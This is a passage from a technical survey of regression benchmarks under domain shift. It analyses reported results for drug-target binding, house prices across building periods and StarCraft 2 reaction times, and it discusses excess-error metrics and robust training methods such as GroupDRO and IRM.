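Therapeutics Data Commons runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark. McNutt and colleagues, in a revision that cites work from 2025, list Otter-Knowledge-Ensemble as its top model, with an R of 0.588. They report slightly higher scores for their own SPRINT-ProtBert and for DTIAM, which they ran themselves. *Learning to Align Molecules and Proteins* (Refahi, Sokhansanj and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.59 for FIRM-DTI, a network that adjusts the molecule's embedding to suit the protein and predicts binding from the distance between the two embeddings. *TxGemma* (2025) gives results for language models of up to 27 billion parameters trained on many drug-development tasks.

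| Model | R in the test years | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| DTIAM | 0.598 | 0.004 |
| SPRINT-ProtBert | 0.593 | 0.005 |
| FIRM-DTI | 0.59 | Not given |
| Otter-Knowledge-Ensemble | 0.588 | 0.002 |
| TxGemma, 27 billion parameters | 0.538 | Not given |
| DeepDTA with ordinary training | 0.427 | 0.012 |

The top four scores are within 0.01 of each other, too close to rank with confidence. By comparison, FIRM-DTI's R ranged from 0.56 to 0.59 when one setting of its loss function was changed. Comparing models on the same test pairs removes some of the chance variation from shared proteins, but probably not all of it.

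The improvement over DeepDTA is much larger, at least 0.16. The top four all use networks that other researchers had already trained on large collections of proteins or molecules, whereas DeepDTA is trained only on the benchmark's training pairs. The extra data may make the split by year a weaker test of forecasting. Otter-Knowledge-Ensemble, for example, is also trained on separate datasets of protein-molecule interactions, which may include results from 2019 or later.

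The benchmark's only official measure is R, and the example code on its page submits a single set of predictions for the whole test period. Huang and colleagues charted results by year in their original paper, but the papers on the leading models give only one overall R each. These scores therefore don't show whether the improvement since 2021 extends to every test year or to proteins absent from the training data.

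## Predicting house prices across building periods

House prices have no standard domain-shift benchmark, in WILDS or elsewhere, so each research team chooses its own building periods for training and testing. This choice largely determines which period has the highest error. For example, houses built from 1900 to 1919 have the highest test error in one study but are the training data in another.

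The shift is also more artificial than the one in drug binding, where the later patents do not yet exist when a laboratory trains its model. Old and new houses are on sale at the same time, so a valuer would normally have recent prices for both. These tasks are best seen as stress tests of a method.

### Three ways to divide the houses

*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) trained on houses built from 1900 to 1950 and tested on houses built from 1951 to 2000. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) and *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) reused this split. *Domain Invariant Learning for Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Exploration* (Zhao, Bian and colleagues, 2023) trained on newer houses and tested on older ones. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu,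 Cui and colleagues, 2022) trained only on the oldest houses.

| | Lin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training houses | 1900–1950 | 1980–2015 | 1900–1919 |
| Test houses | 1951–2000 | 1900–1979 | 1920 onwards |
| Test periods | Not stated, probably decades | Four of 20 years | Five of about 20 years |
| Dataset | Link to Ames, Iowa | King County, Washington | King County in the text, link to Ames |
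| Price scale | Normalised within each building year | Standardised once | Not stated |
| Published error | MSE, mean and worst | RMSE for each period | Chart only |

Only the dataset used by Zhao and colleagues is certain. They sampled 1,304 houses from the King County records. Yu and colleagues also name King County, but they link to a Kaggle competition on houses in Ames. The link is probably the mistake, because they describe 20 possible inputs, including the zip code, which fits the King County file. The Ames file has 79 inputs and no zip code.

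Lin and colleagues link to the same competition and mention 17 inputs without listing them all. Zhao and colleagues also use 17 inputs, and Yu and colleagues have 17 left after dropping three. The papers by Lin and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues share two authors, so the first split may use King County data too.

### Training on older houses

Lin and colleagues compared ordinary training with several methods designed for domain shift. One of these, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features that relate to the label in the same way in every training domain. They divided the training years into five decades to serve as IRM's domains. Their own method, ZIN, infers the domains from an extra variable, in this case the building year, while EIIL infers them from the errors of a first model. In 2025, Wang and colleagues reran some of these methods and added several of their own, the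 best of which was OOD-TV-Minimax.

| Method | Mean MSE, Lin and colleagues | Worst MSE, Lin and colleagues | Mean MSE, Wang and colleagues | Worst MSE, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.476 | 0.670 | Not given | Not given |
| IRM | 0.446 | 0.682 | 0.459 | 0.638 |
| EIIL | 0.963 | 1.391 | 0.364 | 0.495 |
| ZIN | 0.334 | 0.482 | 0.320 | 0.447 |
| OOD-TV-Minimax | – | – | 0.262 | 0.371 |

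If "normalised" means that prices have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each building year, predicting the year's average for every house gives an MSE of 1. ERM then explains about 52% of the variation within building years on average, and 33% in the worst period. EIIL, as Lin and colleagues ran it, does worse than that baseline in the worst period.

IRM has a lower mean error than ERM but a higher worst-period error. Lin and colleagues give no spread for these results. In the rerun by Wang and colleagues, IRM's standard deviations over ten runs are 0.076 for mean error and 0.087 for worst-period error, so neither difference is good evidence that one method is better.

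Mean error and worst-period error also give opposite results for HRM, a method that Lin and colleagues ran with and without the building year as extra information. Adding the year lowered the mean error from 0.462 to 0.422 but raised the worst-period error from 0.572 to 0.587. Lin and colleagues conclude that the extra information made HRM worse, which is true only of the worst-period error.

Wang and colleagues include no ERM result for house prices, so their table doesn't show whether their method beats ordinary training. The ERM result from Lin and colleagues may not be a fair baseline. Using it would suggest a large improvement, from 0.476 to 0.262, but EIIL's mean error differs by 0.6 between the two papers on nominally the same split, so differences in setup and tuning can easily be larger than that improvement. Wang and colleagues also use 15 inputs instead of 17.

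None of these regression results includes an error for new houses from the training period. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) reports accuracy on such houses for an easier task, predicting whether a house sold for more than the average for its year. Ordinary training correctly classified 82.4% of new houses from the training period and 73.9% of later ones. Group DRO, which concentrates on the training domain with the highest loss, reached 74.8% on the later houses, the best of the existing methods compared. Its lead of 0.9 points over ordinary training may be chance, because the accuracy of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 5 points over five runs. In the regression by Lin and colleagues, group DRO had a mean error of 0.689, much worse than ordinary training.

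### Training on newer houses

Zhao and colleagues use Gaussian processes, which predict a house's price from the prices of similar houses, with similarity defined by a formula called a kernel. The plain version ignores domains and serves as the ordinary-training baseline. The domain-invariant version, DIL-GP, searches for the two-group split of the training houses that is hardest for the model, and penalises the model for fitting the two groups differently.

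The table shows the RMSE for each test period, averaged over five runs. Zhao and colleagues number the periods from 1 to 4, and their comments indicate that period 4 is the furthest from the training years. They give no average over periods, so the last column is the average of the other four.

| Model | 1960–1979 | 1940–1959 | 1920–1939 | 1900–1919 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 0.371 | 0.594 | 0.800 | 0.989 | 0.689 |
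| Gaussian process, rational quadratic kernel | 0.365 | 0.442 | 0.604 | 0.901 | 0.578 |
| Random forest | 0.450 | 0.560 | 0.623 | 0.890 | 0.631 |
| Neural network | 0.536 | 0.650 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.722 |
| DIL-GP | 0.291 | 0.371 | 0.489 | 0.543 | 0.424 |

DIL-GP has the lowest error in every period, so it also has the lowest average and worst-period error. Its lead over the plain Gaussian process grows from 0.08 in the most recent test period to 0.45 in the oldest. But much of the plain version's poor performance comes from its kernel. Changing the kernel, without adding any method for domain shift, lowers its mean error from 0.689 to 0.578.

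The neural network has a higher mean error than the plain Gaussian process but a lower worst-period error. Its training is very unstable, which this ranking doesn't show. For the oldest houses, the network's RMSE averages 0.913, and the run furthest from this average differs from it by 0.989. Because an RMSE can't be negative, that run's must have been about 1.90. The other four runs average about 0.67, much better than the plain Gaussian process.

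Yu and colleagues report their house-price results only in a chart. Their method tries to select the inputs whose relation to price is stable, and it beat the other methods, including ordinary least squares, in four of the five test periods. Its lead was largest for the newest houses. They publish mean and worst errors only for simulated data. In one simulation with 1,000 training examples, ordinary least squares had a mean error of 0.435 and a worst error of 0.572, while their method had a mean error of 0.356 and a worst error of 0.415.

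### Direction and width of the periods

Zhao and colleagues found that every model's error rises with distance from the training years. The worst period in these tasks may therefore just be the one furthest from the training data, and reversing the split would probably move it to the other end of the century.

Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation. They chose older houses for the test because they expected the values of these houses to be harder to predict. The article they cite for this is about uncertainty in the general price level between 1880 and 1973, which has little bearing on houses that all sold within about a year. Older houses may still be harder to value for other reasons, such as renovations that the records don't describe well.

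The split can't separate the two explanations, because the oldest houses are also the furthest from the training years. It would help to train a second model on the same number of houses from all periods, as in the PovertyMap control. Training on a middle period and testing on both earlier and later ones would also help.

The worst-period error depends on how wide the periods are, even if the model and the houses stay the same. The RMSE of two merged periods always lies between their separate RMSEs, so merging periods can never raise the worst-period error. Suppose the two oldest periods in the table contain equally many houses. Merging them into one period from 1900 to 1939 would lower the plain Gaussian process's worst RMSE from 0.99 to 0.90 and DIL-GP's from 0.54 to 0.52. DIL-GP's lead would shrink from 0.45 to 0.38.

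Narrower building periods locate a model's failures more precisely, but each contains fewer houses. By the formula used for Crime, an RMSE of 0.989 measured on 100 houses has a standard error of about 0.07. Zhao and colleagues could have reduced the standard error by testing on more houses, since the King County file has more than 21,000 sales. The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process rises steeply with the number of training houses, which is a good reason to train on a sample, but testing takes much less computation.

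### Normalising prices within each building year

Lin and colleagues and the two later papers that use their split normalise the price p of a house by the average and standard deviation of prices for its building year t:

$$z = \frac{p - \text{mean}_t}{\text{sd}_t}$$

The invented example below has three houses from each of two building years. Every house costs exactly $2,000 per square metre.

| Building year | Floor area | Price | Normalised price |
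|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 50 m² | $100,000 | −1.22 |
| 1940 | 75 m² | $150,000 | 0 |
| 1940 | 100 m² | $200,000 | 1.22 |
| 1990 | 150 m² | $300,000 | −1.22 |
| 1990 | 175 m² | $350,000 | 0 |
| 1990 | 200 m² | $400,000 | 1.22 |

The newer houses cost $200,000 more on average, but the average normalised price is the same in both years. A model therefore only has to predict which houses are expensive for their year, not how expensive 1990 houses are in general.

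Normalising the test prices uses the test labels. Converting a prediction of 0 for a 1990 house into $350,000 requires the average price of 1990 houses, and converting any other prediction also requires their spread. A model trained without sales from that period can't supply either. The published errors therefore measure how well a model predicts relative prices, and they could be low even for a model that is no use for valuing a house.

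Normalisation can also change which period is worst, because it divides each period's error by the spread of its prices. Suppose a model has an RMSE of $40,000 for one building year, where prices have a standard deviation of $50,000, and $60,000 for another, where the standard deviation is $120,000. The second year is worse in dollars, but the normalised errors are 0.8 and 0.5, so the first is worse after normalisation. Zhao and colleagues instead describe a single scaling of all prices, which multiplies every period's error by the same number and so can't change their order.

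Normalising only the prices can even create a new shift. In the example, one rule, $2,000 per square metre, predicts every price in dollars. But a model fitted to the normalised 1940 prices learns that a 75 m² house has an average price and that each extra 20.4 m² adds 1 to the normalised price. It predicts 4.9 for a 175 m² house from 1990, whose normalised price is 0. The relation between floor area and label has changed, which is concept shift. Measuring floor area relative to other houses of the same year would remove this shift, but Lin et al. and Wang et al. mention normalising only the prices.

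Building years with few houses also cause problems. If a year has only two houses, their normalised prices are −1 and 1, whether the sale prices differ by $1,000 or $100,000. If it has one, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. The Ames competition has 1,460 houses with known prices, built between 1872 and 2010, or about ten per year on average. If the data does come from Ames, this would affect some years.

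### Whether the building year should be an input

Lin and colleagues list the building year among their 17 inputs, and *Continuous Invariance Learning* also includes it. Wang and colleagues use it to infer domains, but don't say whether it is also one of the 15 inputs for predicting the price.

*LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) removes the variable that defines the split from the inputs of all five of its datasets, so that the model can't use it to identify the domain. The case for this is strongest when the test values lie outside the training range. For example, models trained on houses from 1900 to 1950 can be badly wrong about a house from 1990, because a linear model extends the trend it fitted and a random forest treats the house as if it dated from about 1950.

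But the building year can also contain information that the model needs. In the example above, average floor area rises by 2 m² per year. If it rises steadily and its spread stays the same, this formula gives the normalised price of any house:

$$z = \frac{\text{area} - 75 - 2\,(\text{year} - 1940)}{20.4}$$

A linear model with both inputs could learn this relationship from older houses and be exactly right for 1990. Without the building year, the model would overestimate the normalised price of most newer houses.

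Removing the age variable doesn't hide the domain either. Langseth and colleagues use Boston Housing, where each row is a census tract, as one of their datasets. They train on tracts with newer housing and test on tracts with older housing. After they removed the age variable, 9 of the 11 remaining inputs still differed by more than half a standard deviation between the two groups, so a model could often predict the group from those inputs.

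Whether to keep the building year as an input depends on the purpose of the test. A valuer knows when a house was built and would want a model that uses it, but a researcher testing how well other relationships carry over to other building periods has reason to leave it out. The choice can change the ranking of methods, so reporting results both ways would be most informative, but none of these papers does this for house prices.

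Langseth and colleagues also provide a check on whether a gain is related to domain shift. They asked language models for plausible regression coefficients and pulled the fitted coefficients towards these instead of towards zero. The best version reduced the MSE from 44.1 to 39.2 (11.2%) on the older Boston tracts and by 13.2% on held-out tracts with newer housing. The method therefore improved prediction in general rather than specifically under the shift. The study has only one test domain, so it has no separate worst-domain error.

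### Housing experiments without a shift

Schneider and colleagues also tested ADA on housing data from California and Boston, but they split the data at random, so the training and test data come from the same distribution. A low error in these experiments shows that ADA helps with prediction without domain shift, but does not show whether it helps with unseen building periods. Langseth and colleagues divided the same Boston dataset by housing age, so results on "Boston Housing" from two papers may come from quite different tests.

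## Predicting reaction time across player ranks

SkillCraft uses records of games of StarCraft 2, a real-time strategy game. A model predicts a player's reaction time from other measurements of the same game. Researchers train it on lower-ranked players and test it on the best ones. The worst-domain error is unstable. With ordinary training, the RMSE in the worst rank is 10.2 in one paper and 7.9 in a rerun with the same code, although the average error hardly changes.

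### Game records and the label

In *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool in the Study of Complex Skill Learning*, Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013) studied which abilities distinguish players at different skill levels. They asked players in online gaming communities to submit a recording of one match and complete a survey. The game places players in leagues by skill, so the researchers used league as a measure of expertise.

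Players see only part of the map at a time and keep moving their view. The label, action latency, is how long a player takes on average to first act after moving the view to a new place. Thompson and colleagues call it a close analogue of reaction time in laboratory experiments.

The 17 inputs include the player's age, hours of practice and actions per minute. Some of them describe the same visits to the map as the label, which is the time before the first action in a visit. On average, a player makes 18.4 visits a minute with 0.46 seconds between them, so a visit lasts about 2.8 seconds. The first action comes after 0.72 seconds, and about four more follow. The model receives the number of visits, the gaps between them and the actions per visit, so it can estimate the length of a visit and mainly has to predict how much of it passes before the first action.

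This prediction has little practical use, because anyone with the recording can measure the latency directly. The task is useful only for testing methods.

The label's unit is also easy to get wrong. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SkillCraft1 Master Table Dataset* (2013) lists latency in milliseconds, but also notes that the game records time in its own units, about 88.5 to the second. In *skillcraft1* (Blair, Thompson and colleagues, 2013), a copy of the dataset on the OpenML platform, the latency column has a mean of 64 and a standard deviation of 19. Thompson and colleagues report a mean of 720 milliseconds, which is about 64 game units. The published errors are therefore almost certainly in game units of 11.3 milliseconds, so an RMSE of 10.2 is about 115 milliseconds.

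### Which ranks are held out

Yao and colleagues give the size of each part of their split but don't name the leagues. The league sizes reported by Thompson and colleagues fit the split in only one way:

| League, from lowest to highest | Players | Part of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | 167 | Training |
| Silver | 347 | Training |
| Gold | 553 | Training |
| Platinum | 811 | Training |
| Diamond | 806 | Validation |
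| Masters | 621 | Test |
| Grandmaster | 35 | Test |
| Professional | 55 | Test |

The test ranks are the three highest, so the model has to extrapolate beyond the skill levels in its training data, much as it does on the house-price tasks. Because the validation league lies between the training and test leagues, good validation results may not carry over to professionals.

Two of the three test domains are very small. Thompson and colleagues left the 35 Grandmasters out of their analysis because the group was small and included both casual players and professionals. The UCI file still includes them, and the benchmark treats them as a full domain.

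Unlike the other players, the professionals gave no survey answers, because Thompson and colleagues took recordings of their tournament games from gaming websites. Age is missing for 55 players, weekly hours of practice for 56 and total hours for 57. These are almost certainly the professionals, plus one or two others for the practice hours. Yao and colleagues filled each gap with the average over players, so the model's input lists an average amount of practice for people who train six to nine hours a day.

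### Rank depends on reaction time

Domains in SkillCraft are levels of skill, whereas those in the other tasks are places or periods, and fast reactions are part of skill. Thompson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish players two leagues apart, such as Gold and Diamond. Latency was one of the two most useful measurements in four of the five comparisons and the fourth most useful in the other. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* converts latency into an equivalent league to make results easier to interpret.

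The distribution of labels therefore shifts between training and test, with shorter latencies in the test leagues. This alone would be harmless if the inputs explained the difference. But rank can also change the relation between inputs and label. For a player with inputs x and latency y in league d, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(y \mid x, d) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(d \mid x, y)}{P(d \mid x)}$$

The shift is pure covariate shift only if the fraction equals 1, meaning that latency is unrelated to league once the other inputs are known. This is unlikely, because latency was clearly the most important measurement in the Gold–Diamond and Platinum–Masters comparisons, even though the classifiers also had most of the benchmark's inputs. Among players with the same inputs, those in higher leagues probably react faster. A model trained on the lower leagues would then overestimate latency in the top ones,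 even if it had learned the relation in its training data perfectly.

This is concept shift, but Yao and colleagues justify C-Mixup with a theory of covariate shift. A good score for C-Mixup on SkillCraft is therefore weak evidence for that theory.

### Variation between training runs

Schneider and colleagues reran ordinary training (ERM) with the same settings and split sizes as Yao and colleagues, so the test players should be the same. The table shows RMSE in game units, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

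| | Yao and colleagues | Schneider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average RMSE | 5.887 ± 0.362 | 6.147 ± 0.407 |
| Worst-rank RMSE | 10.182 ± 1.745 | 7.906 ± 0.322 |
| Gap between them | 4.295 | 1.759 |

The average error is slightly higher in the rerun, while the worst-rank error is 2.3 lower. ERM appears to fail badly in at least one rank in the original paper, but the rerun suggests a much milder problem.

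The instability is visible in the original results. Three runs with a standard deviation of 1.745 must have a highest and lowest result at least 3.0 apart, so changing only the seed changed the worst-rank error by more than the difference between the two papers. If the results of single runs are roughly normally distributed, the averages of two sets of three runs would differ by 2.3 or more about one time in seven from the choice of seeds alone. The papers therefore don't contradict each other, because three seeds are too few to measure this error reliably.

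Because the standard deviation is 1.745, a researcher would need about 50 runs to reduce the standard error of the mean to 0.25. That many runs is feasible for a three-layer network trained on data from 1,878 players.

Extrapolation is a likely reason for the instability. Networks that fit the lower leagues equally well can give very different predictions for players unlike any in the training data. The small test ranks make this worse, because a few extreme predictions can determine the result. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 5.9 for 34 Grandmasters and is wrong by 50 units, or 0.56 seconds, for the last one:

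$$\sqrt{\frac{34 \times 5.9^2 + 50^2}{35}} \approx 10.3$$

That single prediction would raise the RMSE for the whole rank from 5.9 to about the published worst-rank figure.

Such a change may barely affect the average, especially if the average is pooled over all test players, because 87% of them are in Masters. If the worst rank is Professional, lowering its RMSE from 10.2 to 7.9 would reduce the pooled RMSE by only about 0.3, which is less than the standard deviation over seeds. The mean domain RMSE would fall by about 0.8. Neither paper names the worst rank. If the average is pooled, the worst rank can contain at most about a third of the test players, so it can't be Masters.

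### How much the choice of players explains

The worst rank also looks bad partly because some test players happen to be hard to predict. By the formula used for Crime, an RMSE of 5.887 has a standard error of 0.17 in Masters, 0.56 in Professional and 0.70 in Grandmaster. If the model were equally good in all three ranks, the highest measured error would be about 0.44 above their shared true error on average. With the same total number of test players split equally among the ranks, that gap would be only about 0.23.

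Chance in the choice of players therefore explains about a tenth of ERM's gap in the original paper and a quarter in the rerun. The formula assumes normally distributed errors, so the rest of the gap must come from real differences between ranks or from a few very large errors.

The uncertainty is larger for a rank whose true error is high. An RMSE of 10.2 has a standard error of about 1.0 with 55 players and 1.2 with 35. The uncertainty from using only three seeds is also about 1.0, but more seeds wouldn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few players.

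### Hard domains and failed generalisation

Even a reliable worst-rank error would not show why the model does worst on that rank. Its training data may have included no players of that rank, or the available inputs may not be enough for any model to predict their reaction times well.

SkillCraft has several sources of error that no model can remove. The label is an average over a single game, so it varies with how that game went. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* also notes that latency differs between the game's "races" (the factions players choose from), but race is not among the inputs. Models also have less information about the professionals, whose survey answers are missing.

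Comparing the error in the test ranks with the error for new players from the training ranks isn't enough to show how well the model generalises, because latency may be harder to predict in some ranks than in others. If latency varies more among slow players, the model could have a lower RMSE among professionals than in Bronze and still generalise badly.

The better comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data, as in the WILDS control for PovertyMap. For SkillCraft, a researcher could add half of the players from each top league to the training data, remove the same number of players from the lower leagues, and test on the other half of the top-league players. Swapping the halves would give a result for every player in the top leagues. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Schneider and colleagues report such a control.

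### Excess error

Excess error, also called regret, builds this comparison into the measure. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define it as a model's error on a distribution minus the lowest error that any model of the same class could reach there. With squared error, the excess error of a model f in domain d is:

$$\text{Excess}_d(f) = \text{MSE}_d(f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \text{MSE}_d(g)$$

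Here 𝓕 is the class of models under consideration, such as all networks of a given design. Suppose the class contains the best possible predictor for the domain, f_d, which gives the expected label for each input. The error then splits into noise with variance σ_d² and the distance between the two predictors:

$$\text{MSE}_d(f) = \sigma_d^2 + \mathbb{E}_d\big[(f_d(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

Subtracting the lowest possible error removes the noise, so the excess error is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the best possible ones.

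The invented example below shows how much this can matter. The unavoidable error is the RMSE of the best possible predictor.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable error | 8 | 3 | |
| RMSE of model A | 8.1 | 6 | 8.1 |
| RMSE of model B | 8.3 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Excess MSE of model A | 1.6 | 27 | 27 |
| Excess MSE of model B | 4.9 | 7 | 7 |

Model A has its highest RMSE in domain 1, but its predictions there are almost as good as possible. In domain 2, its RMSE is twice the unavoidable error. A researcher who looked only at worst-domain RMSE would try to improve the model in domain 1 instead of domain 2.

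Which model is better also depends on the measure. A has the lower worst-domain RMSE because both models have their highest RMSE in domain 1, the noisy domain, where A does slightly better. B has the lower worst-domain excess error because it does much better in domain 2 and only slightly worse in domain 1. Within each domain, the models rank the same under both measures, because excess error subtracts the same amount from each model's error.

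### Noise and worst-case training

Researchers have developed excess error mainly as a training objective. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) trains for the worst-case excess error because the lowest achievable error can differ between contexts. Agarwal and Zhang show what can go wrong when a model isn't trained this way. In their example, one distribution always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must use the same prediction for both, either 0.3 or 0.6.

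| Prediction | MSE, constant distribution | MSE, noisy distribution | Worst MSE | Worst excess MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst error gives a prediction of 0.6, which is 0.5 away from the constant value of 0.1. This lowers the error by only 0.03 on the noisy distribution, where any prediction has an error of at least 0.25. Minimising the worst excess error gives a prediction of 0.3, which is reasonably close to both means.

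In *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) make the same point for regression in general. The domain with the most noise can dominate the maximum MSE, but noise levels don't affect which model minimises the maximum excess error, provided the model class contains the best predictor for each domain. They also prove that the worst-case guarantee for new mixes of the training domains holds for excess error as well as for MSE. That guarantee doesn't apply to SkillCraft, because the professionals aren't a mix of Bronze to Platinum players.

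Excess error can also lead to a worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang give a second example with three models, where ε is very small.

| Model | Error, distribution 1 | Error, distribution 2 | Worst error | Worst excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

f₂ has a lower worst excess error than f₃ by a tiny margin, ε, even though f₃ has less than half of f₂'s error on distribution 2. f₃ has the lower worst error, and Agarwal and Zhang consider it arguably the right choice. The excess error on distribution 1 is large because f₁ is perfect there, but f₁ does very badly on distribution 2. A model that has to serve both domains may not be able to match the lowest error possible in one of them.

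Excess error also doesn't measure harm. It can be zero for a group of people for whom the model's predictions are unavoidably poor, even though they still bear the consequences. Excess error is what someone needs when trying to improve the model's generalisation, but deciding whether to use the model requires the full error.

### The cost of a reference model

Nobody knows the lowest possible error in a real domain, so researchers estimate it by training a reference model on data from that domain. According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), Agarwal and Zhang obtain this baseline by running ordinary training separately on each distribution. *Taking a Moment* proposes a different objective that adapts to unknown noise levels. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) calls the baseline a distribution's "intrinsic difficulty", and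 its method keeps a separate model for each distribution throughout training.

In a benchmark, the reference model needs labelled data from the test domains. The labels exist, but small domains have too few of them. A linear model with k normally distributed inputs, fitted to n players from a rank, has this expected error on new players from the same rank:

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2\,\frac{(n+1)(n-2)}{n\,(n-k-2)}$$

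With 17 inputs, this baseline is only 3% above the noise variance σ² for the 621 Masters players, but 2.1 times σ² for the 35 Grandmasters. Subtracting it would make the excess error in Grandmaster look far too small, or even negative. Training the reference model on all leagues together, as in the PovertyMap control, would help, but its error would then also depend on how well one model can fit every league.

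Freni and colleagues also study the negative reward, which needs no reference model. It is the model's error minus the error of always predicting zero, a sensible baseline once the labels are centred. This removes the noise too, because both errors contain it. But it also subtracts the variation that a good model could explain, so a domain with little to explain can rank worst even if the model is perfect there.

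Published results provide another way to estimate part of the excess error, because the unavoidable error in a domain can't be much higher than the lowest error any model has achieved on it. On SkillCraft, Schneider and colleagues report a worst-rank RMSE of 6.877 for their method, ADA, with the same kind of three-layer network, so in at least one run no rank had an RMSE above 6.9. Unless chance lowered the error in the small ranks, the unavoidable error must be at or below that level in all three ranks.

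For the ERM result of Yao and colleagues, this gives a minimum excess MSE in the worst rank:

$$10.182^2 - 6.877^2 \approx 103.7 - 47.3 = 56.4$$

At least 54% of ERM's squared error in that rank was therefore avoidable, so the rank's difficulty can't be the main reason the error is high. The same calculation gives at least 24% for the rerun by Schneider and colleagues. The true shares may be much higher, since a better model could show that more of the error was avoidable.

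## Whether training for robustness lowers worst-domain error

At least part of the error of ordinary training (ERM) in the worst SkillCraft rank was avoidable, so a better training method could in principle reduce it. GroupDRO is the most direct attempt, because it minimises the largest error among the training domains instead of the average. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues on unseen domains, GroupDRO has a better worst-domain score than ERM on Crime and SkillCraft, but a worse one on PovertyMap and drug-target interaction.

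### Five training objectives

Let L_e(f) be the mean squared error (MSE) of model f in training domain e, and let E be the number of training domains. ERM minimises the error over all training points together, so large domains count for more. GroupDRO minimises the highest of the domain errors:

$$\min_f \;\max_e\; L_e(f)$$

V-REx minimises the average of the domain errors plus a penalty on their variance, with a weight β that the researcher chooses:

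$$\min_f \;\frac{1}{E}\sum_e L_e(f) + \beta\,\text{Var}_e\big(L_e(f)\big)$$

The V-REx penalty can favour a model that is worse in one domain and no better in any other. For example, if one model has errors of 1 and 3 in two domains and another has an error of 3 in both, the second has the lower V-REx objective whenever β is above 1.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a network as two parts, a function Φ that turns the input into features and a final layer w that turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features for which one final layer is the best choice in every training domain:

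$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e L_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_v L_e(v\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

In practice, researchers replace the condition with a penalty. CORAL instead penalises differences between domains in the features' means μ_e and covariance matrices C_e:

$$\min_f \;\frac{1}{E}\sum_e L_e(f)+\lambda\sum_{e<e'}\Big(\lVert\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\rVert^2+\lVert C_e-C_{e'}\rVert^2\Big)$$

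CORAL penalizes differences in mean features between domains. In regression with a linear final layer, domains with the same mean features get the same mean prediction. But average wealth differs between countries, and average reaction time differs between player ranks, so a strong CORAL penalty pushes the model away from correct predictions.

Fish favours models for which the gradients G_e of the domain errors point in similar directions:

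$$\min_f \;\frac{1}{E}\sum_e L_e(f)-\gamma\sum_{e<e'} G_e\cdot G_{e'}$$

The product of two gradients is positive when a small training step that lowers the error in one domain also lowers it in the other. Optimising this product directly takes a lot of computation, so Fish uses an approximation.

### Why a low training maximum is no guarantee

Worst-domain error is an upper limit on the error for new mixes of the same domains, but not for a country absent from training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states more generally that, with data from only some of the possible domains, minimising the worst case over all of them is impossible without restricting how the domains may differ.

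Suppose that metal roofs indicate wealth equally well in every training country. In each of them, a model that relies on roofs has an MSE of 0.2 and one that relies on roads has an MSE of 0.4. GroupDRO chooses the roof model because its highest MSE in any training country is lower. V-REx also chooses it, because both models have zero variance across the training countries and the roof model has the lower average MSE. The roof model also meets IRM's condition, because the same way of predicting wealth from roofs is best in every training country. If the government of a new country has given metal roofs to its poorest villages, the roof model might have an MSE of 1.5 there, while the road model stays at 0.4. Adding another training country would help only if the relationship between roofs and wealth were different there.

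GroupDRO works much better when the worst test domain also occurs in training. On the toxic-comment dataset in WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that it raised accuracy in the worst demographic group from 56.0% to 70.0%. All the other WILDS datasets involve unseen domains, and GroupDRO didn't beat ERM on any of them. Koh and colleagues tested three robust methods, and only CORAL beat ERM on one of these datasets, which consists of camera-trap photos.

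A flexible network can also fit its training data almost perfectly. The training error in every domain is then close to zero, as are the maximum and variance of these errors, so GroupDRO and V-REx have almost nothing to reduce. Koh and colleagues stopped training early, which keeps the training errors above zero.

### Results on four tasks

Yao and colleagues compared nine methods. The table shows their results for ERM and the five methods above. Better results have a higher R and a lower RMSE.

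| Task and measure | ERM | GroupDRO | V-REx | IRM | CORAL | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap, average R | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| PovertyMap, worst R | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Crime, average RMSE | 0.134 | 0.138 | 0.129 | 0.127 | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| Crime, worst RMSE | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.166 | 0.152 |
| SkillCraft, average RMSE | 5.887 | 6.155 | 6.059 | 5.937 | 6.353 | 6.356 |
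| SkillCraft, worst RMSE | 10.182 | 8.131 | 7.444 | 7.849 | 8.272 | 8.676 |
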